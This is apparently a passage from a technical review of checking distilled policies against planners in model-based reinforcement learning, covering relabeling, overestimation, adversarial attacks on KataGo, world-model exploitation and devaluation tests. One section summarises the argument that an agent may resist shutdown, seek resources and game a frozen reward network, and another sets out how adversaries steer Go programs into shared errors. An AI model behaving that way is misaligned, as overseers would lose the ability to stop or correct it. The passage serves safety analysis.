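value of the recorded action ≈ predicted reward + γ × value at step t + 1

The search at step t can use this number instead of exploring that branch again. Over 100 training updates on Pong, this reduced tree-search calls from 13,284 to 6,089 and the average time per search from 1.08 to 0.69 milliseconds. Xuan and colleagues prove that the search still concentrates on the best action as the number of simulations grows. With a short search, however, an error in one value can spread back to earlier states.

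ReZero also relabels all stored states periodically in large batches, rather than searching a small batch before every update. Together, the changes reduced the time for 100,000 steps of experience from 4.0 to 1.0 hours in Pong, from 10.1 to 1.9 in Seaquest, and from 15.3 to 4.5 in the board game Gomoku.

To save more time, ReZero lets the network choose actions without search during data collection. The stored states are then ones the policy reached by itself, including any it drifted into. Relabeling them trains the policy on the planner's choices in those states, as in DAgger, and also refreshes old search targets, as in Reanalyze.

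*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for simulated robots that needs less computation. BMPC trains on batches of 256 samples, but it runs the planner on only 20 samples in every tenth update and puts the results back in the store for later use. It therefore replans about 0.8 percent of the samples it trains on, compared with 99 percent or more in earlier methods. Replanning adds 10 to 20 percent to the training time. Doing it less often made the policy worse, and doing it more often brought little improvement.

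### Value estimates for a policy that doesn't act

BMPC builds on TD-MPC2, a widely used method for robot control that doesn't train its policy to copy the planner. In TD-MPC2, the planner looks three steps ahead and then relies on a value estimate. The planner chooses the robot's actions, but the value estimate is based on the network policy taking over after those three steps.

That suits a planner that soon hands control back, like the one in *Back on Track*. In TD-MPC2 the planner keeps control, so the estimate is misleading when the gap between planner and policy is large. Spieler and Behnke (2026) measured this gap in *Dream-MPC*. On a set of standard control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 with the policy alone. On a set of robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 67 percent of the time with the planner and 38 percent without it.

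*TD-M(PC)²* found that the value estimates in TD-MPC2 can be far too high and stay that way:

| Simulated task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

According to the paper, this happens because the planner collects all the data and avoids the places where the policy would go. Suppose the hospital robot greatly overrates a loading bay. On trips from the ward, the planner sees a better route and never visits the bay, so nothing corrects the estimate. On a trip from the kitchen, the bay lies just beyond the planner's short view, and the robot heads straight for it. A policy that followed the highest estimate would have gone to the bay earlier and discovered the mistake.

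The paper also proves an upper limit on the performance gap between planner and policy, based on the gap in the previous round of training. The limit is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a three-step search, it multiplies the previous gap by about 66, so the gap could grow, but the proof doesn't show that it must. The experiments are stronger evidence. Keeping the policy close to the planner's stored choices greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks. A variant that only copied the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks tested.

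BMPC closes the gap by training the policy to copy the planner and then estimating the value of that policy. On seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, it needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach 90 percent of the final score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. By the end of training, its policy performed almost as well alone as with the planner. Wang and colleagues found no improvement when they used the copied policy only to suggest actions to the planner; the gain came from using it to learn the value estimates.

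Spieler and Behnke found that on a running task with the simulated dog, TD-MPC2's estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. These errors were smaller than *TD-M(PC)²* had reported, and BMPC's were smaller still. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the cause may be more complicated than a steady upward bias.

Regret depends on these value estimates, so a large gap makes it unreliable for spot checks. The measured regret could be too large or too small.

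### When an old target is worth keeping

A new search doesn't always give a better target. If the value estimate has become overconfident, the new search may settle firmly on a bad action where an older one kept several good options open. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, a study from September 2026, therefore asked which old targets are still useful. Their method keeps a stored target only if

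exp(Q(s, a_P) / λ) ≥ average of exp(Q(s, aᵢ) / λ)

where a_P is the planner's stored action, the aᵢ are actions sampled from the current policy, Q is the current value estimate, and λ controls how much the best samples count. Suppose λ is 1, the planner's action is worth 5 points, and two samples from the policy are worth 4 and 5.5. The planner's action beats the samples' average of 4.75. But exp(5) is 148.4 and the average of exp(4) and exp(5.5) is 149.6, so the method skips the target. The exponential gives extra weight to the policy's better action.

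The share of stored targets that passed fell quickly below 50 percent during training and then to about 20 percent. Serra-Gomez and Moerland compared GEM-MPC with PO-MPC, the earlier method it builds on, across humanoid tasks:

| Method | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PO-MPC, no relabeling | 697.0 | 6.4 hours |
| PO-MPC with BMPC's relabeling scheme | 728.0 | 14.0 hours |
| GEM-MPC without the filter | 738.9 | 8.3 hours |
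| GEM-MPC | 762.5 | 9.2 hours |

GEM-MPC also uses two policies to guide its planner, and the third row shows that this contributes more to the improvement than the filter does. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the time saving is clearer than the score gain. In this test, relabeling more than doubled PO-MPC's training time, well above the 10 to 20 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for BMPC.

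The filter is reasonable for improving performance but risky as a safeguard against drift. Serra-Gomez and Moerland note that errors in the value estimates can affect its decisions. If the robot's value estimate wrongly favours the left corridor, the filter discards the stored advice to turn right, even though that label would correct the policy. Engineers who use relabeling to counter drift should have people review a sample of the discarded targets, starting with those where the planner and policy disagree most.

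### What relabeling can't repair

Relabeling only works on stored states, and most systems delete old data to make room for new. BMPC's store holds a million steps. In a store that size, the hospital robot's record of a blocked fire exit would be deleted after about 28 more hours of driving. Engineers should keep a permanent collection of rare and dangerous states and relabel it whenever the planner changes.

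A small network may be unable to fit all the planner's choices however many examples it gets. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best available policy, so more rounds can't push the bound below uTε. Retraining such a network on drifted states may improve the robot's driving beside the laundry carts but make it worse elsewhere. The network may also lack information that the planner has. The Mario planner had access to the game's internal state, while the policy received only features of the screen. If two situations have the same features but require different actions, relabeling can't teach the policy to tell them apart.

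The planner may be wrong, for instance because its world model is poor. DAgger's bound limits only how much worse the policy is than the planner. If the planner underestimates the risk of a collision in the main corridor, every round of relabeling reinforces training the policy to go there. If the policy had learned from experience to avoid the corridor, relabeling can even remove that correct choice.

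Relabeling also destroys evidence that something has changed. Retraining on the junction makes the policy agree with the planner there, so the disagreement disappears whether or not anyone found its cause. Suppose the robot's later training rewards faster deliveries, and this has started to push it past the patients' bedrooms. Relabeling the corridors that the engineers checked brings the robot back to the quiet route there, but the reward for speed remains and may have the same effect in a wing that nobody checked.

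Even near-perfect agreement between a policy and its source planner doesn't show whether a different planner would do better or worse. BMPC's policy almost matched the planner that trained it. When Spieler and Behnke gave trained BMPC policies a different planner, the score on a humanoid reaching task rose from 2,117 to 4,348, but the success rate on a button-pressing task fell from 100 to 67 percent.

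Engineers should record each disagreement and look for its cause before they train on it. They should also keep a random sample of the checked states out of training. If they check 3,000 states and hold out 300, agreement on the other 2,700 after retraining shows mainly that the network has fitted its targets. By the rule of three, agreement on all 300 would put the new policy's disagreement rate below about 1 percent in states like those. Engineers still need to spot-check the new policy on its own trips, since it may drift somewhere else.

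## Shared errors when the planner relies on the network it checks

Relabeling passes the planner's mistakes on to the policy. The policy's mistakes can also reach the planner, because most modern planners use a trained network while they search. If the network's error leads the planner to the same wrong action, a spot check shows no disagreement, and neither escalation nor relabeling corrects the error.

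### Where the network enters the search

In AlphaGo Zero and its successors, the network guides which moves the search examines, so a move with a very low probability may get no visits. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 0.001 and puts nearly all the rest on another move, whose average value is 0.1. If an untried move starts with a value of 0, as in AlphaZero, the formula from Braun's chess engine first tries the best move after about 6,300 simulated paths. A search of 1,600 paths would end without trying it, and its choice would match the network's.

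The network also supplies the value estimate where the search stops. If it rates a lost position as won, the search carries that rating back up the tree. More simulations help only if they reach deeper positions that the network rates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

In robots, the world model is often a network too. The rules of Go specify exactly what each move does, but a learned model has to infer the effects of actions from recorded trips, often the same ones the policy learned from. If a bed never came out of a lift during those trips, the policy hasn't learned to slow down near lifts, and the world model doesn't predict that a bed could come out.

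Training can then preserve the error, because a mistake that the search fails to correct goes into the next set of training targets.

### What shared errors do to a spot check

Suppose the policy is wrong in 1 percent of states. If the planner is also wrong in 1 percent of states, independently of the policy, it is right in 99 percent of the states where the policy is wrong. If the planner instead repeats 70 percent of the policy's errors, checking the policy against the planner catches only 30 percent of them.

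| In 100,000 decisions, all checked | Independent errors | Planner repeats 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 990 | 300 |
| Missed | 10 | 700 |

Checking more decisions doesn't help, since the table already assumes that the planner checks every one. Shared errors also raise the upper limit that checks can place on the total error rate. By the rule of three, 30,000 checks that find no errors put the rate of detectable errors below 1 in 10,000. If only 30 percent of errors are detectable, the limit on the total error rate is about 1 in 3,000.

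Engineers can make this correction only if they know what share of the policy's errors the planner repeats. Comparing the policy with the planner doesn't reveal this share, because the two agree on repeated errors as well as on correct decisions. Engineers need cases where the right answer comes from another source, such as a simulator, a solved game or an accident report. If they collect 200 known policy errors and the planner repeats 140, the estimate is 70 percent, with a margin of about six points. The true share may be higher, since people are more likely to know about errors that are easy to notice.

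### KataGo and the limits of longer search

The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo has one network that guides a tree search and learns from it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

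| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger people recognise easily.

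For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted with over 99 percent confidence that it would win. The prediction often collapsed just one move before the capture, so a trigger based on the network's confidence would have started a longer search too late.

The win rates don't show how often search repeats a particular mistake, but Wang and colleagues also examined single decisions. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each was KataGo's last chance to win, and in each KataGo had played a losing move after 1,600 visits. They then gave it more time:

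| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

A spot check with 500,000 visits would therefore have caught eight of these ten errors, using about 300 times the computation of the original search. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The fully trained adversary had practised against longer searches, and its traps took more moves to complete. In its wins against the ten-million-visit version, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games.

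A small amount of search largely fixed a different error. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. It beat the network without search in 99.9 percent of games. A stronger version that exactly simulated KataGo's search won 88 percent of games when KataGo used 8 visits, but only 8 percent when it used 16. This is probably because the loss was a single reply away, so a short search could reach the end of the game and take the result from the rules instead of the network.

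The ring attack also works on other programs. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs with their own networks. The team's Go expert learned the method from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Engineers who used Leela Zero to check KataGo would therefore have had a checker with at least some of the same weakness.

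### Three defences that new attacks defeated

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training games. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program. With 65,536 visits per move, the programs still lost many games:

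| Defence | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

After the nine rounds of training, KataGo won most games against every earlier adversary. Attacking it also took more computing. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing as the defended program, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

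The transformer result matters most for choosing a checker. The transformer had its own architecture and learned only from its own games, so it shared no weights or training data with KataGo. The original adversary, without retraining, still won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

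Later in 2024, *ResTNet* presented a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it does better than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions but is still vulnerable. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the three defences, KataGo's developer noted that the new attacks on the transformer and the nine-round version were still ring attacks.

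All these rates come from opponents that steered the game toward KataGo's errors. The same errors are much rarer in ordinary games. A hospital robot has no opponent trying to trap it, so engineers shouldn't expect its planner to fail in 72 percent of difficult cases. But they can't conclude from a long record of ordinary trips that the planner would catch a serious error.

### A network that contradicts itself

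A planner that plays perfectly may still have errors in its network that its moves don't reveal. AlphaGo Zero's training loss has one term for the move probabilities and another for the value estimate, and neither requires the two outputs to agree. The network can therefore give most of its probability to a winning move while rating the position as lost.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured these contradictions in AlphaZero. For each legal move, they took the network's value v for the position after the move and turned the values into probabilities:

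π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

The sum covers all legal moves b. The divergence KL(π_p‖π_v) then measures how far these probabilities are from π_p, AlphaZero's usual move distribution.

Researchers tested AlphaZero on games small enough to have known answers. In tic-tac-toe, it learned to play perfectly with search, but its value estimates were badly wrong in some positions, mostly ones that training had rarely or never visited. To find more errors in larger games, the researchers made AlphaZero play its least favoured moves, which led it into unfamiliar positions. In Connect Four, they found 52,768 positions near the end of the game with large value errors. The average squared error was 2.36, on a scale where 0 is correct and 4 means the network predicted a certain loss in a won position.

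Their remedy lets AlphaZero choose some training moves from its value estimates instead of its search. It also adds rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing for each position the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

| Test positions | Contradiction (KL), before and after | Squared value error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 1.41 → 0.327 | 2.63 → 1.20 |
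| Connect Four | 0.975 → 0.425 | 2.36 → 1.29 |

Engineers could use contradictions as a warning. With 30 legal moves, checking for them takes about 30 passes of the network, compared with thousands for a full search. But the remedy also makes the warning less reliable. In 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, it reduced contradictions by 76 percent but value error by only 55 percent, so the two outputs probably agree on a larger share of the remaining error.

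Disagreement between the network's outputs can also be a false warning. Grupen and colleagues trained another version of AlphaZero from random tic-tac-toe positions, which gave it very accurate values, but its outputs still contradicted each other. When both outputs are wrong in the same way, comparing them does not reveal the error. This seems to have happened in KataGo's ring positions, where the network rated a losing game as nearly won and the search kept choosing moves that lost it.

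### When a longer search chooses worse

Longer searches usually help in Go, even if they don't help enough. In some decision problems, they lead to worse choices, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. Researchers discovered it around 1980 in fixed-depth searches of artificial games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in the kind of tree search used in Go programs.

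The experiments used games in which every position is either won or lost with best play. Whenever a player has a winning move, each of the other moves loses with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 every move keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does. For each combination of settings, the experiments compared the search's accuracy after 10 simulations with its accuracy after up to 100,000, using 500 games. At γ = 1, longer searches did worse whatever the other settings. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely, and at γ = 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

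This happens because this kind of search averages the results below each move. Suppose there are two moves at every turn and γ is 1. Right after the decision, the correct move leads to a won position and the wrong one to a lost position, so the averages differ completely. One turn deeper, the share of won positions differs by only a half, then by a quarter, and after ten turns by less than a thousandth. A search that spreads its visits evenly over deep positions therefore gives the two moves nearly equal averages, even if it assigns the true value to every position it visits.

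Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that longer searches can lead to worse decisions even with perfect values, but their proof requires extreme exploration. For a search of 1,000 simulations, the exploration constant c would have to be about 8,500, while in practice it is usually near 1. In their experiments, the effect also appeared at much lower values of c. They estimated that the critical rate is above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled. Yet chess programs clearly benefit from longer searches, and earlier work found the pathology only in certain endgame-like parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah. One explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, so averaging does less damage.

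Engineers can test for the problem by plotting the quality of a planner's decisions against the length of its search, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend. The test is more urgent for a planner with a learned world model, because a longer search has more chances to run into the model's mistakes.

### Plans that exploit the world model

A search keeps the plans with the lowest predicted penalty. Some of these are good plans, and others only look good because the world model underestimates their penalty. Suppose the hospital robot's planner compares two routes. The first has a true penalty of 7 points, which the model predicts correctly. The second has a true penalty of 10, but the model predicts 5, so the planner chooses it. The more candidates the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one with an error like this.

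In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (November 2026), Tian, Wen and Li measured how often a planner produces *adversarial* plans, which the model predicts will reach the goal but which don't. In their main task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner is a cross-entropy search that normally runs for 30 rounds and tries 300 sequences of 25 actions in each. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator from the same starting point.

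Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The final 30-round plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, a share the researchers call the *adversarial rate*.

The final plan sometimes failed on problems that the search had already solved, and the rate varied widely over 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. It was between 14 and 68 percent in seven combinations and 8 percent or less in the other six, including two with no such failures. Normal tests can miss the difference because replanning often lets a robot recover from a bad plan.

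A monitor can't rely on the model's predictions to find the bad plans. Tian and colleagues tested several measures for separating good plans from bad ones, using problems that the search had solved at some point. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Results were between 0.46 and 0.63 for measures of how unusual the predicted states were. This makes sense because the search had chosen the failing plans for predictions that looked successful. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image.

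### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues improved the planner by checking each plan's actions against the states the model predicted for them. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive states. If a planned action is a movement of five units but the predicted states look like a movement of two, the action and the prediction don't match.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place. For example, five steps of one unit each have the same total as steps of 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1. The network therefore estimates only the total. On one task, a version that tried to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average. The planner then minimises

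predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r

Here r is the average squared mismatch between the planned and recovered totals. σ_c and σ_r are the spreads of the predicted costs and the mismatches over the current candidates. They put the costs and mismatches on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the check.

| Planner on Wall | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
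| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty when five predictors disagree | 61% |
| Check on single actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check on totals | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected data | 82–85% |

The check added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time and reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 percent. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 percent without replanning and from 70 to 81 percent with it. But none of the six planners that rarely lost a solved problem improved significantly, and five of them scored lower with the check.

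The researchers traced the trouble on Wall to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the data worked best, but engineers first have to discover the error, while the round-trip check helped without that knowledge.

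These results suggest that searching longer, the usual advice when a spot check finds that policy and planner disagree, can make the check less reliable. On Wall, a policy that had copied a good plan from round 11 would disagree with the worse plan from round 30, and the check would wrongly count this against the policy. Before engineers use a planner to check a policy, they should run the planner on about 50 separate problems, carry out its plan after every round, and find the round after which the success rate starts to fall.

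### Comparing remedies by their independence

An additional check is most useful if it catches errors that the planner misses. Suppose the policy makes 1,000 errors and the planner catches 300 of them. A second planner built on the same network catches 400, including all 300 that the first planner caught, so it adds 100. A crude check used instead of the second planner catches only 20 percent of errors, but its misses are independent of the first planner's. It therefore catches 140 of the 700 errors that the first planner missed, for a total of 440. The crude check catches half as many errors overall as the second planner, but 40 percent more of those the first planner missed.

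The remedies tested so far differ in how much they have in common with the policy:

| Remedy | What it still shares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer search | Network and world model | KataGo still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits; success on Wall fell to 28% |
| Several networks | Data and training method | 61% success on Wall |
| New architecture and new games | Training method | 78% of games lost |
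| Round-trip check | Data and state encoding | 76% success on Wall |
| Running plans in a simulator | Only what the simulator gets wrong | Exposes every failure the simulator can reproduce |

The Go and robot results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies exactly, but the comparison within Wall is direct. Five predictors trained on the same faulty data tend to make the same mistake, so a penalty for disagreement among them helps less than the round-trip check. That check uses the same data, but it compares a plan's actions with the model's prediction. It would still miss a plan whose actions match a false prediction. If the hospital robot's model predicts an empty corridor and the planned movements fit that prediction, the mismatch is zero even if a visitor is standing there.

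Retraining on known failures fixes the errors that engineers have found, but it can also make the policy and planner agree on errors that nobody has found. Engineers therefore need at least one check outside the training loop.

For a hospital robot, this could be a simple program that uses laser scanner distances and the walls on a floor plan to test whether the robot's next few seconds of movement would hit anything. It would be a poor planner, but its mistakes would have little to do with the network's. Engineers could also use a planner that searches the simulator directly, as Mehta and colleagues did with AIProbe, or ask a person to review a sample of decisions on which the policy and planner agree. In Go, an amateur who has heard of the ring attack can spot a danger that KataGo misses after a billion search visits.

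### When the objective is wrong

All these remedies test whether the planner finds good plans for its objective. If the objective is wrong, the policy and the planner share the mistake, even when the world model, value estimates and search are perfect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that keeping the intrinsic cost fixed, as LeCun's design does, prevents it from drifting but doesn't ensure that it was right to begin with. Some of the drives LeCun suggests could work against human control. For example, an agent that wants to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Removing that drive wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has resources and can't be switched off.

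Byrnes also considers how engineers might build one of LeCun's social drives. They could ask people to label videos by how happy the people in them seem, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the cost module. The network would have to score situations very different from those in its training videos. The trainable critic, which predicts future costs, would have the same problem with plans unlike anything the agent had done.

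The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with unusually good scores. Byrnes describes an agent that edits videos of happy people until strange textures push the frozen network's score far above that of any real scene. The Wall planner did something similar to its world model. In Byrnes's example, the error is in the objective, so even an accurate prediction of the result would not expose it.

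Suppose the hospital adds a network to the robot's objective that scores how calm patients look on camera. The network also gives a high score to a mural of smiling faces near the lifts. The planner learns to take routes past the mural, and the policy copies them. Every spot check measures zero regret. A longer search finds the mural more reliably, and the round-trip check passes because the robot goes where the model predicts.

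*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes a separate module that records how much each part of the cost usually contributes to a plan. Normally, concern for people might dominate the plan for a whole day, while saving power dominates small movements. If a plan depends much more than usual on gaining power or resources, or if the situation is new, the module makes the agent plan again at a higher level or changes the settings of the part that proposes actions. The reply also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan fits human standards of ethics and science. It admits that the module could fail unexpectedly and that the design offers no guarantee. In the discussion below it, Byrnes objected that he had no idea what code would carry out these suggestions, even if it had to satisfy only one person's standards.

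The proposed module adds some independence because it examines the components of a score as well as the total. It could flag a robot that plans its whole day around its battery. But it takes its figures from the same cost terms as the planner. On the route past the mural, it would record an unusually large contribution from the patients' calm, which is the kind of plan it was meant to encourage. The policy, the planner and the module would all agree on the route even though the patients would be no calmer. Engineers would learn that only by asking the patients or the nurses, whose answers don't depend on the robot's objective.

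## Testing whether the policy follows a changed objective

While the objective stays the same, a policy that responds to it and a policy that repeats stored habits can choose the same actions. At night the hospital robot turns left whether it has just compared the two corridors or has only stored the rule "at night, turn left". Watching it for longer won't show which it is doing, but changing the objective can. In a *devaluation test*, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth and checks whether the behaviour changes before any retraining on that behaviour. Psychologists developed the test to study habits in animals.

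### Rats that no longer want the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to its food pressed less. The two aversions were about equally strong in a later test, so the difference came from which food the rats disliked.

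The lever delivered no food during the main test. If it had, even a rat acting purely from habit would have tasted the unpleasant food after each press and gradually learned to stop. Without food, the rats could only combine two things they already knew: that the lever had produced this food and that they now disliked it. Pressing declines in any rat that stops getting food, so the experiment needed a control group.

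After much longer training, rats usually keep pressing for food they no longer want. Keramati and colleagues model this as a decision to stop planning. But rats can also fail the test because the devaluation hasn't taken effect. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't very hungry. Experimenters therefore have to confirm that the outcome has lost its value before attributing continued pressing to habit.

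Habits have been much harder to produce in people. By 2018 only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) failed to produce this effect in any of five experiments, two of which closely copied the original.

In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals in response to signals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some practised responding to each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist's, and the amount of practice made no significant difference. In another experiment, people pressed buttons for snacks. One group averaged 2,105 presses in a day and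 another 11,407 over three days. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups reduced their pressing for it by a similar amount.

De Wit and colleagues warn that even longer training might have worked. Their participants also switched between two responses, while rats in the classic experiments had only one. Rats that choose between responses tend to stay sensitive to devaluation. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret human tests. *Kicking the habit* (2018) found that people who had seemed to act out of habit in one kind of test still knew things about the outcomes that could have guided their choices.

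For engineers, the practical lesson is to measure a policy's response to a changed objective rather than guess it from the length of training.

### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned the devaluation test into an experiment for learning programs. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two exits, here called left and right, and only the exits give a reward. The test has three phases:

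1. The program trains everywhere until its behaviour settles. The left exit gives 4 points and the right exit 2, so from almost everywhere the best choice is to go left.
2. The left exit's reward falls to 1. The program now trains only in a small area around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode. It can therefore discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
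3. The program trains everywhere again. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause training, start the program roughly midway between the exits and record how often it reaches the right one.

A program that plans well with an accurate model should go right from the first test in phase 3. The experimenters measure any delay with

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where fᵢ is the share of runs in test i that reach the right exit in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If tests come every 1,000 steps and the shares are 0.2, 0.7 and then 1, the LoCA regret is 800 + 300 = 1,100 steps. It measures the time needed to adapt, unlike the regret of a single action.

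| Method | Task | LoCA regret (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that recomputes every value | Grid | 0 |
| The same planner, with five times as many states to learn | Grid | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the current state's value | Grid | 1,720 |
| Sarsa (no world model) | Grid | 14,920 |
| MuZero, best setting | Mountain Car | 2,240 |
| Sarsa | Mountain Car | 7,300 |

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero adapted to the changed objective faster than Sarsa, which learns action values directly from experience. But it didn't adapt immediately, even though it searches before every move, and increasing the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference. PlaNet, a planner that learns its world model from images, couldn't learn the original task, so van Seijen and colleagues didn't score it.

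One result on the grid suggests a reason for MuZero's delay. A model that predicted a single step ahead had a LoCA regret of 1,680 steps, while models that predicted where the program would be after two or five steps had regrets of 24,870 and 34,770. These longer predictions had a built-in assumption that the program would keep behaving as it had before. The five-step model was the best of the three at learning a single task from scratch, so ordinary training results would have favoured the model that adapted worst.

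### Planners that failed

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) made LoCA a pass-or-fail test. A method passes if it does nearly as well as possible from every starting point, both before the change and after training only near the changed exit.

The first comparison was between three simple planners that had learned the original task about equally well. The one that passed predicted one step at a time and updated value estimates for states all over the grid. The second also predicted one step at a time but updated only the state it was in, so the new reward never affected its estimates for more distant states. The third used two-step predictions based on its old behaviour. Both planners that failed earned less than Sarsa, which kept going to the left exit and collected 1 point. They mostly moved back and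 forth between the exits and earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains a policy on experience generated by its world model. The task was to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Both systems failed whether they kept or cleared their old data. When they kept it, the outdated rewards made the devalued target look better than it was. When they cleared it, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else, and PlaNet's results were similar. A simpler method passed with a linear model but failed with neural networks.

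Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) remedied this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by deleting the oldest sample from nearby states, rather than the oldest overall, when the store receives a new sample. They used a separate network, trained early on, to identify which states are close together. New data then replace outdated data near the exit, while data from other places remain.

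With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural-network method all passed. In Mountain Car, the store needed only about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary store failed even with 4.5 million. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and only in tasks that were easy to explore. Reaching a target in the arm task took about 25 actions, and they caution that longer tasks may also require better planning.

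Their experiments also show why one measurement isn't enough. On a small grid, two methods with large ordinary stores of samples scored close to the best possible after the change, and would have passed a test run at that point. Their performance then declined as new samples pushed out the old ones and the model forgot the rest of the grid.

These failures matter for spot checks because a planner that hasn't adapted to the new objective can't be used to check whether a policy has. Engineers should test the planner with a method like LoCA before relying on it to judge a policy.

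### A protocol for a distilled policy

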